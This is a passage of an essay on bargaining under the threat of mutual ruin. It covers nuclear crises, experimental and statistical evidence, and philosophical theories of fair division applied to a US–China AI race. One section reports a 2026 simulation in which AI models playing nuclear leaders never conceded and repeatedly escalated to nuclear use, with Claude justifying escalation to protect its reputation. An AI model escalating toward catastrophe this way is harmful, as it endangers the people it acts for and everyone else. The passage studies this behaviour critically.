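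Governments also differ from students in how they decide. They have advisers and time to work out what a deal is worth, which might bring their choices closer to what the theory predicts. But they also answer to publics and rivals at home who may punish a settlement that looks humiliating. The students were mostly anonymous and met each partner briefly, while the United States and China know each other well and expect to keep dealing for decades. AI developers are closer to governments than to students in most of these respects, but they can go bankrupt or lose their staff if they fall behind.

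The precise percentages are therefore poor guides to what states would do, but the results that depend on incentives should carry over better. A recipient who can take a payment and still fight has the same temptation whether the payment is 15 points or a share of the solar system, and an unknown threshold weakens the motive for restraint at any scale. The taste for fairness is harder to interpret, because it made deals more equal in Aberdeen but led students in the American experiment to reject payments that would have left them better off.

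None of these experiments tests the whole problem. Milinski's players share the cost of preventing a disaster but have no prize to divide. The students in Jena and in the American experiment divide a prize, but a breakdown harms them only through what they choose to do to each other. In a closer test, two people would negotiate over a prize. If they failed to agree, they would enter a contest that one of them was more likely to win and that had a known chance of wiping out both their earnings. Varying the risk of losing everything would show whether danger makes deals more frequent, and whether it moves the stronger player's share towards one half as Nash's solution predicts.

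## Does running a greater risk win concessions?

Experimenters cannot put a real catastrophe at stake, but leaders in nuclear crises have raised the danger of a war that would ruin both sides while bargaining over bases, borders and cities. If such crises are contests in risk-taking, as Schelling thought, the side willing to run the greater risk should usually have won more concessions.

### The Cuban missile crisis

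In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began installing nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach much of the United States. American spy planes photographed the sites in October. On 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles under UN supervision. Two days later the United States moved to its second-highest military alert.

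Both sides risked nuclear war, though the Soviet Union had more to lose. The United States had many more weapons that could reach its opponent, and far stronger conventional forces around Cuba. But even a few Soviet missiles could have destroyed American cities. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and one half. If giving in was as bad for him as prevailing was good, Powell's formula implies that he should have accepted a one-in-three risk only if war was at most five times as bad as giving in, even if Khrushchev was certain to back down as long as war was avoided. Kennedy surely thought war was worse than that. Either his estimate was too high, or the crisis had become more dangerous than he would have chosen.

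Some of the danger was outside either leader's control. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without orders from Moscow. The same day, American naval crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

Khrushchev agreed the next morning to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba. He had also made a secret concession the evening before, when his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that American nuclear missiles in Turkey would be gone within a few months, as long as Moscow kept quiet about it. The United States had removed them by the end of April 1963. They were already outdated, and submarines could do their job, so Washington lost little by giving them up.

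Who won the crisis depends on the starting point. Kennedy got what he demanded compared with mid-October, when the Soviet missiles were going in. But compared with the spring, before Khrushchev decided to send them, the Soviet Union had gained a promise about Cuba and the removal of the missiles in Turkey, and had given up only weapons it had just installed. Khrushchev's gamble therefore won concessions too, although it looked like a humiliation and contributed to his fall two years later. For years the public did not know that the bargain included the missiles in Turkey, so the crisis looked like a victory for firmness.

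The crisis also fits the view that danger helps opponents reach agreement, since both leaders became more willing to compromise as war came closer. One case is not enough to tell how much of the outcome was due to American nuclear superiority, how much to American conventional strength near Cuba, and how much to the fear both leaders shared.

### What the statistics count

In *Winning with the Bomb*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) examined crises between 1945 and 2000 and found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail against opponents without nuclear weapons. This advantage shrinks or disappears when both sides have nuclear weapons. Their data include 79 pairs of opponents in 36 crises with at least one nuclear state.

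In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) studied only crises between nuclear states, using 52 pairs of opponents from 20 crises. He found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. He explains this with brinkmanship theory, in which a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can tolerate a greater risk of one. But Higgins and colleagues reanalysed his data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that the result did not hold under other reasonable ways of classifying the cases and building the model.

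Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. A state makes a compellent threat to get a rival to change something, for example to leave a territory, and a deterrent threat to keep it from acting. Nuclear states succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other states 32 per cent. Once Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for differences in stakes, conventional strength and other factors, the estimated rates were 29 and 41 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

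They explain this by the limits of the weapon. A nuclear bomb can destroy a disputed city but cannot capture it. Using one would bring sanctions and isolation, and a state demanding a change rarely has its survival at stake. Brinkmanship could make a nuclear threat more believable, but leaders dislike giving up control. Nuclear states staged shows of force in 78 per cent of their disputes, compared with 74 per cent for other states. This weakens the study as a test of brinkmanship, because if nuclear states hardly ever take extra risks, their average record is weak evidence of what happens when they do.

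A larger problem with all three datasets is that few of their cases contain a nuclear threat. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, a draft of *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), Downes and Glaser (2024) found nuclear threats in 6 per cent of Beardsley and Asal's cases, 17 per cent of Kroenig's, and 12 per cent of the threats that Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute to nuclear states. In the Congo in 1964, Belgian troops in American aircraft rescued hostages and Moscow complained. The crisis data that Kroenig used record this as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although neither superpower had threatened the other.

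The definition of success also matters. Sechser and Fuhrmann count a threat as successful if the target met every demand and the challenger did not use force. They ignore anything the challenger gave in return, so the Cuban missile crisis counts as a success just as an outright surrender would.

Downes and Glaser found only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945.

| Date | Who threatened whom | Demand | Result, as Downes and Glaser judge it |
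|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Unconditional surrender | Success |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal region | They left, very probably for other reasons |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Failure |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Failure |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Success, with gains for both sides |
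| June 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Failure |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Success |
| October 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Failure |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | Egypt complied, very probably for other reasons |
| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorists and hand over 20 suspects | Slight compliance that did not last |

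Ten crises are too few to establish a success rate. If they were a random sample from a larger set of possible crises, then with three successes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

The two Soviet threats to China make the most informative comparison because they involved the same states and the same demand. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, and China did not respond. In August, Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a strike on the real sites, and China returned to the talks. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that the threat worked but call the victory "feeble". In October, President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert for more than two weeks to get the Soviets to press North Vietnam for peace. He wanted the Soviets to notice but not the American public, so the alert was too limited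 to be convincing, and nobody in Moscow could tell what it was for.

### The crises that never happened

Historians can count only the crises that occurred. If the less resolute side gives way before a crisis begins, as in Powell's auction, their counts leave out the other side's easiest victories.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a state with a large nuclear advantage wants something from 100 rivals. Sixty give way quietly, and 10 of the other 40 back down in a crisis. A state without the advantage also wants something from 100 rivals. Twenty give way quietly, and 24 of the other 80 back down in a crisis. The stronger state gets its way 70 times and the weaker one 44 times. But a researcher who sees only the crises will find a success rate of 25 per cent for the stronger state and 30 per cent for the weaker one, and may conclude that the advantage is useless.

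Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for this kind of distortion. They found that 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent of other states' demands. If nuclear states picked only the hardest fights, their share should have been higher than that of other states. Many of the nuclear states' failures were over small matters, such as North Korea's refusal to return an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, in 1968. A statistical model that estimated both whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would work produced much the same result.

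Downes and Glaser also doubt that the record omits many quiet concessions. Historians would notice a large one, and a government that feared a nuclear threat could usually wait to see whether it came. They think selection matters for a different reason. Each side decides at every stage of a crisis whether to continue, and the less committed ones drop out. By the time anyone makes a nuclear threat, the two remaining sides are likely to be well matched, so their arsenals and interests no longer predict who will win. The outcome should then depend on what happens during the crisis, and more dangerous signals should work better. That would support Schelling, but by their own account only one case involved such repeated escalation.

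They expect the nuclear balance to matter more when the threat comes as a surprise. Japan did not know in 1945 that the United States had an atomic bomb. Khrushchev knew about American weapons but expected to finish installing his missiles before anyone found them, so he had not planned for a nuclear confrontation. An AI race could produce similar surprises if one state revealed a capability its rival had not suspected. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, likewise argue that nuclear crises follow several different logics, which helps explain why studies that average over them disagree.

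### Smaller wars under a nuclear threat

Danger can also shift a conflict to a lower level of violence. If each side expects the other to do almost anything to avoid nuclear war, a limited attack may look safe. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following spring, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain positions near Kargil. India lost more than 500 soldiers retaking the heights, but ordered its air force not to cross the line. Pakistan withdrew in July under American pressure. The nuclear danger may have encouraged Pakistan to attack and India to limit its response, but Pakistan still failed to keep what it had seized.

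After an attack on its parliament in December 2001, India in turn tried to pressure Pakistan by massing troops on the border and moving nuclear-capable missiles towards it, but won few lasting concessions. The two countries were still fighting limited battles in May 2025, when they exchanged air, missile and drone strikes for four days.

Russia's war in Ukraine shows a similar split between deterring others and winning concessions from them. *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine*, a review from the Arms Control Association, describes Russia as using force and implicit nuclear threats to coerce Ukraine and deter the West. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, writes that when Russia faced a serious defeat around Kherson in autumn 2022, concern about nuclear risk reached a level not seen since the Cuban crisis. Western governments sent weapons but did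 not send their own troops to fight. However, Ukraine did not surrender territory to avoid a nuclear strike, and Russia retreated from Kherson city that November.

### AI models in a simulated nuclear crisis

The leaders in these crises were all human. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the AI models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

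On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and chose what it would actually do. Both moved at the same time. Their 30 options, adapted from Kahn's 1965 "escalation ladder", ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic pressure and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers that ranked them. Occasionally an accident replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and its opponent could not tell that this was unintended.

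Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose any of them, even when it was losing. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest move any of them made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it went at least as far as using tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
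| Games in which it went at least as far as threatening a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Escalation seems to have helped GPT-5.2 win. It was restrained when there was no deadline, and lost every game. When a deadline made defeat final, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won most of them. But most games ended when one side overpowered the other, and GPT-5.2 did not win by frightening its opponents into giving way. Opponents stepped back after only 25 per cent of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, and after only 18 per cent of actual nuclear uses.

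Three games reached all-out nuclear war, which Gemini chose in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly lower level of violence, and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

Payne offers two explanations for the lack of concessions. Training may have left the models able to learn to escalate but not to surrender, or they may have judged that any concession would ruin their reputation. In one game Claude explained a huge escalation by arguing that backing down would teach every rival that pressure worked. Human leaders reason like this too, but Kennedy also found a way to give up the missiles in Turkey without appearing to.

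A government might still let AI bargain for it because automated threats can be more credible. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) which suggest that this is true of nuclear threats because people have less control over them, which is also what made Perimeter frightening. The advantage depends on the rival being able to give way. If both governments delegated to systems like those Payne tested, neither system would give way. When Claude played against itself, the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh, although each side considered the other's word highly credible.

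### How far the simulation reaches

Several features of the game favoured escalation. Some scenarios included a warning that backing down could cost a state its other allies, and the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Because both sides moved at once, neither could make a concession conditional on receiving one in the same turn, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to end the Cuban missile crisis. Most importantly, every game had a winner, including the three that reached all-out nuclear war, so a model that took this into account had less reason to avoid ruin than a real government does.

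The tournament also had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have conceded more. Payne mentions an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which AI models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models are now old, and newer ones have replaced the three Payne tested.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a much broader test, gives a different impression. It tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. Each scenario described a choice between two actions, with the consequences for both parties. The table shows how often the models chose the action that was best for the two parties together.

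| Type of situation | Average of 15 models | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken: each side wants the other to back down, and it is worst if neither does | 77% | 91% | 91% |
| Trust dilemma | 57% | 31% | 85% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 59% | 18% |

Chicken is the game closest to brinkmanship, and the two models that also played in Payne's tournament did very well at it. They refused every concession over a long crisis in the tournament, but usually held back in Chicken, where they faced a single choice with its consequences spelled out. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since many Chicken scenarios score one side giving way as highly as both holding back. But history, deadlines and concern for reputation, which are all present in real negotiations, probably matter too.

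GPT-5.2's 31 per cent in the trust dilemma is more worrying if an AI race has that structure. Models also differed in how often they cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent, so a government could change how hard its AI bargained by choosing another model. Cobben and colleagues found that changing the rules of the interaction improved results by up to 31 per cent, and adding a mediator helped most.

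### When the risk paid

When nuclear threats worked against a nuclear-armed rival, the demands were small. In 1969, China only had to return to talks. Khrushchev had to remove missiles he had just installed, and he received something in return. Japan gave up far more in 1945, but it could not retaliate in kind, was already losing the war, and had just come under Soviet attack.

Threats failed when a country demanded that a rival able to fight back give up something it had long defended, as in Berlin. They also failed when the rival could not tell what the threat was meant to achieve, as with Nixon's nuclear alert. At Kargil, Pakistan seized territory first and relied on the risk of nuclear war to deter India from retaking it, but still had to withdraw.

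A demand for most of the long-term future would resemble the demand for Berlin much more than a request to resume talks. But the state making it might have more at stake than any government in these crises did, and Downes and Glaser expect large stakes to make a threat more believable. Reiter, reviewing Sechser and Fuhrmann's book in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, similarly suggests that nuclear coercion may be more likely to work when the stakes are highest. The state's rival would have just as much to lose by giving in, however, and no nuclear crisis has shown what happens when both sides believe everything is at stake.

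## Should willingness to risk ruin count in dividing the future?

Even if a state could win most of the future by threatening a race, that would not show that it should have that share. Bargaining theory mainly predicts what self-interested parties will accept. Some philosophers have also used it to work out what each party ought to receive, while others think this confuses fairness with power.

### A pianist and a trumpeter

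According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), Richard Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), he imagined two neighbours who can hear each other play, a classical pianist called Luke and a jazz trumpeter called Matthew. The table gives their preferences, each on his own scale from 0 to 1.

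| | Luke (piano) | Matthew (trumpet) |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

If they cannot agree, both will play. That is the worst outcome for Luke, but Matthew prefers it to silence, so Matthew has less to fear from disagreement. Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's. Nash's solution would favour Matthew even more, leaving Luke with one evening in 14.

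Braithwaite worked out how large an advantage each man could secure over the other in open conflict, then looked for the arrangement that was best for both while preserving that advantage. This requires a common unit for the two men's preferences. Suppes (1958), in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, admired the project but pointed out that Braithwaite justified his unit with intricate geometry, which might not persuade the neighbours.

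Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objected to the whole approach: "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness." In his version of the example, Matthew plays the drums, Luke plays violin sonatas, and Matthew does not care whether Luke plays. By Braithwaite's reasoning, it would be fair for Matthew to play as often as he liked.

The earlier example in which only A feared ruin has the same structure. A and B had equal chances of winning, but Nash's solution gave A 20 per cent of the future and B 80 per cent because B feared a breakdown less.

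Rawls accepted that game theory might describe how rational egoists behave. The game theorist Ken Binmore, who defends Nash's solution, also separates description from ethics. He writes in *Social Contract II* (1988) that the solution has no merit as an ethical concept and that, as with 2 + 2 = 4, the only issue is whether it is accurate. He thinks ethical decisions require comparing how much different people gain or lose, and Nash's axioms rule out such comparisons. The figure of 20 per cent is therefore a prediction about A and B, and someone can accept it while thinking the division unjust.

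### Leaving threats out of the starting point

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) keeps the idea of a bargain but changes its starting point, which may not include anything a party gains by making others worse off. He calls this rule the proviso, after John Locke's condition that people who acquire property leave "enough, and as good" for others.

Part of Gauthier's defence is practical. In a passage quoted in *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), a blog post about his book, he says that if you seize what I have produced and then propose a deal, I may have to accept it, but I will not voluntarily comply. Cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, because it depends on ideology, entrenched history or one side's better technology.

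A party that threatens to race is offering its rival relief from a danger the party itself would help create. Under the proviso, it could not count that danger in its favour. Without the danger, each side in the example above can expect half from a race, so they split the future equally.

The proviso may be worse for a party that is behind. In the earlier example, where A had an 80 per cent chance of winning and both sides faced a 30 per cent danger of ruin, Nash's solution gave A 71 per cent. Removing the danger raises A's share to 80 per cent. To avoid this, the proviso would also have to exclude whatever A would gain by subjugating B. But A might outgrow B peacefully and claim most of the solar system before B could get there, and it is unclear whether that would make B worse off in Gauthier's sense.

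### Starting from actual power

The economist James Buchanan thought that bargaining had to start from what people could get without any rules. *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of his book *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) available on Econlib, describes people in anarchy who divide their effort between producing goods, defending them and taking other people's. The outcome settles into a "natural distribution", which may be very unequal. Everyone could still gain by putting less effort into attack and defence, so even very unequal people have reason to agree to disarm.

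The next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, shows what happens when power shifts. Suppose anarchy would give A 10 units and B 2, and an agreement raises these to 15 and 7. Later, A comes to think that anarchy would give each of them 6. Buchanan suggests that A might then accept a new division of 13 and 9 to make the agreement more secure. B would still lose by returning to anarchy, but only 1 unit, while A would lose 9. (Nash's solution would now give each 11.)

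An AI treaty would come under similar strain if what each side could expect from a race changed and the treaty's terms fell far behind. Buchanan also thought that unequal parties might need a one-sided transfer before they could agree to disarm. Lemieux (2014), in *Something Troubling in James Buchanan's Theory*, calls the passage where Buchanan argues this "intriguing or troubling". The transfer can look like a sensible side payment or like tribute.

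Buchanan concludes that if some people are much stronger than others, the contract may resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong in return for a little more than subsistence. He says he is explaining how rules could arise, and that recognising that reform has to start from the status quo does not mean defending it.

Binmore (2007) argues in *The Origins of Fair Play* that fairness evolved as a way of balancing power, not as a substitute for it, which is another reason to take power seriously. Hunter-gatherers share meat roughly equally, but they do so mostly because others would punish them if they didn't, and they hoard food when they think they can get away with it. A fair division of the future would likewise do little for the weaker side if nobody could make the stronger side respect it.

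This is a strong argument about what will last, but using it as a rule for dividing the future would encourage each side to become more dangerous before talks began.

### Choosing without knowing who will win

Rawls wanted the parties to settle their principles before they knew which disputes they would face. Each would then choose as if "designing a practice in which his enemy were to assign him his place". He meant this to apply to nations as well as individuals. Rawls later said that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up over a society's history, in a statement quoted in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025).

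Rawls's best-known version of the idea is the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose social arrangements without knowing what position they will occupy. Harsanyi had used a similar device and concluded that rational people would maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utility. Rawls thought they would instead make the worst position as good as possible.

The parties could disagree about risk. Suppose one treaty would provide 100 units of value but carry a 1 per cent risk of ruin, while a slower, safe one would provide 90. If ruin is worth 0, the riskier treaty is worth 99 on average, so Harsanyi's method ranks it higher. The method ranks the safe treaty higher only if ruin is worth less than −900. A party that considered only the worst possible outcome would choose the safe treaty in either case.

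Forethought suggests that two powers are behind a partial veil of ignorance while neither knows which of them will win. An early deal might therefore treat both well, whereas a later one would depend more on threats and on what each could get without a deal.

But this veil hides only who will win. A received 20 per cent in the example even though the odds were already even. Settling early protects a power from the consequences of falling behind, but a rival can still exploit its fear of ruin.

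The table compares the starting points in the two examples.

| Starting point | A's share if the odds are even but only A dreads ruin | A's share if A has an 80% chance and both view ruin alike |
|---|---|---|
| The race as it would happen, with Nash's solution | 20% | 71% |
| The same race without the danger of ruin | 50% | 80% |
| A veil of ignorance, with Rawls's rule | 50% | 50% |

Harsanyi's rule would also give an even split if extra resources mattered less to a party the more it had. If every unit mattered equally, any division of the same total would be equally good.

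In the left-hand column, both sides would prefer an even split to a race. In the right-hand column, A would refuse an even split because it can expect 56 per cent from racing. Rawls's 1958 account assumes that the parties are equal enough that none can dominate the others, so it may not apply to a race with a clear leader. Binmore thinks that people use something like the veil in everyday decisions, such as who goes through a door first, but that their sense of fairness did not evolve for problems on the scale of a nation state.

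Defenders of the veil can reply that the parties still have to choose among the divisions both would accept. Many of the students who bargained in Aberdeen split the money equally, and governments might find an even split easier to defend at home than one based on fear.

### What a fearless party can fairly ask for

At even odds, a party that minds ruin less than its rival almost never needs the larger share to make peace worthwhile, though it might say that it does. A race with no danger of ruin would give it an even chance of the whole future, which is worth half the future to a party that values every unit equally. A danger of ruin lowers that value unless the party would rather have ruin than half the future. In the example, B needs only 35 per cent to prefer peace but gets 80 per cent. It would get 50 per cent if A feared ruin no more than B does, and it gets the other 30 points because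 A is more afraid.

This gives A a principled reason to offer half and no more. Whether A should hold to that offer is a question of prudence. If B would really race, 20 per cent of the future is far better for A than a race worth −0.25. But A should first ask what would make B carry out the threat, because, as Binmore notes, a party can announce a commitment without actually making one.

Conceding also rewards recklessness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which people meet in pairs and each demands a third, a half or two thirds of a prize. They get what they demand if the two demands are compatible, and nothing otherwise. More successful demands become more common over time. From most starting points, everyone ends up demanding half. Demanding two thirds does better than demanding half only if people who ask for a third outnumber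 those who ask for half by more than three to one. The model describes a population rather than two superpowers, but other governments would notice which demands succeeded.

Behind a fuller veil of ignorance, neither power would know which of them would be the fearful one. A rule that rewarded fearlessness would then give each an equal chance of getting 20 or 80 per cent of the future. A power that valued every doubling of its resources equally would consider this only as good as a guaranteed 40 per cent, so it would prefer an even split.

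### Would the settlement bind later generations?

A permanent division would have to outlive the people who signed it. Buchanan argues that people who have given their word are honour-bound to keep it, even if they come to think the terms unfair, but that their children, who have the same selfish reasons to cheat, may feel no such duty. In his illustration, violations rise from 0.001 to 0.01 per cent of all behaviour although enforcement has not changed. The community can then either spend more on enforcement or renegotiate the terms.

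He thinks people are more likely to respect inherited rules if their position is within the range they could expect from a new negotiation. The heirs to A's 20 per cent might comply as long as B could still credibly threaten a race. If that threat disappeared, they would probably expect something closer to half and see little reason to accept less.

Rawls argues that people can have a duty to do their part in a practice even if they never promised to. If they knowingly accept the benefits of a fair practice, they must do their part when their turn comes, and cannot wait until then to reject it. But this duty depends on the participants accepting the practice as fair, and A's heirs might not. B could answer that without the deal the heirs might never have existed. That is a good reason for them to be glad of the peace, but it does not show that B was entitled to 80 per cent.

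Courts can release people from contracts signed under duress, though Forethought notes that they do so only in fairly extreme cases. If every treaty signed under threat were void, a frightened power could not secure peace through concessions, because its rival would not trust the agreement. A treaty could instead let both sides renegotiate their shares while holding them to their safety commitments, the protection that later generations need most.

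### Those who bear the risk without a seat

Forethought presents voluntary deals as improving every party's prospects without hurting anyone else. That would be true of a treaty that only made a race less likely. But a treaty that divided all future resources between the United States and China would leave nothing for other countries, where about four fifths of the world's people live.

Two negotiators can also settle for too little safety. Suppose they share resources worth 1 under a deal that leaves a 10 per cent danger of ruin, and they could halve that danger by giving up 8 per cent of the resources. The deal's expected value to them together is 0.90 as it stands and 0.874 with the extra safety, so they decline. If ruin would also destroy something worth 1 to outsiders, the extra safety would be worth 0.05 to those outsiders, nearly twice what the negotiators would lose by adding it.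 Outsiders could in principle compensate the negotiators for that loss, unless they have not been born yet.

The theories treat these outsiders differently. For Buchanan, what people get depends on what they could defend or take, so a small country would get little and future people nothing of their own. Gauthier's proviso forbids taking advantage of others, but he justifies accepting it by the benefits of cooperating with them, and future people can offer nothing in return. Rawls's 1958 principles cover everyone a practice affects, and the parties behind a veil could also be ignorant of their country and generation. This approach protects outsiders best in theory, but it relies on the two strongest powers to choose a standard that would require them to give up a great deal.

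AI systems raise a harder problem, because nobody knows whether they could have interests of their own. A theory based on power would include an AI that could threaten the negotiators, even if it felt nothing, and exclude one that could suffer but was helpless. A veil of ignorance doesn't settle the matter either, because someone must first decide whether a party behind the veil might turn out to be an AI.

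Forethought suggests restricting how owners may use their resources, to prevent what others would regard as major harms or wrongs. A treaty could apply these limits to the treatment of future people, and of AI systems if they turn out to have interests. This would give outsiders some protection without a vote, but they would depend on the two signatories to enforce the limits against each other.
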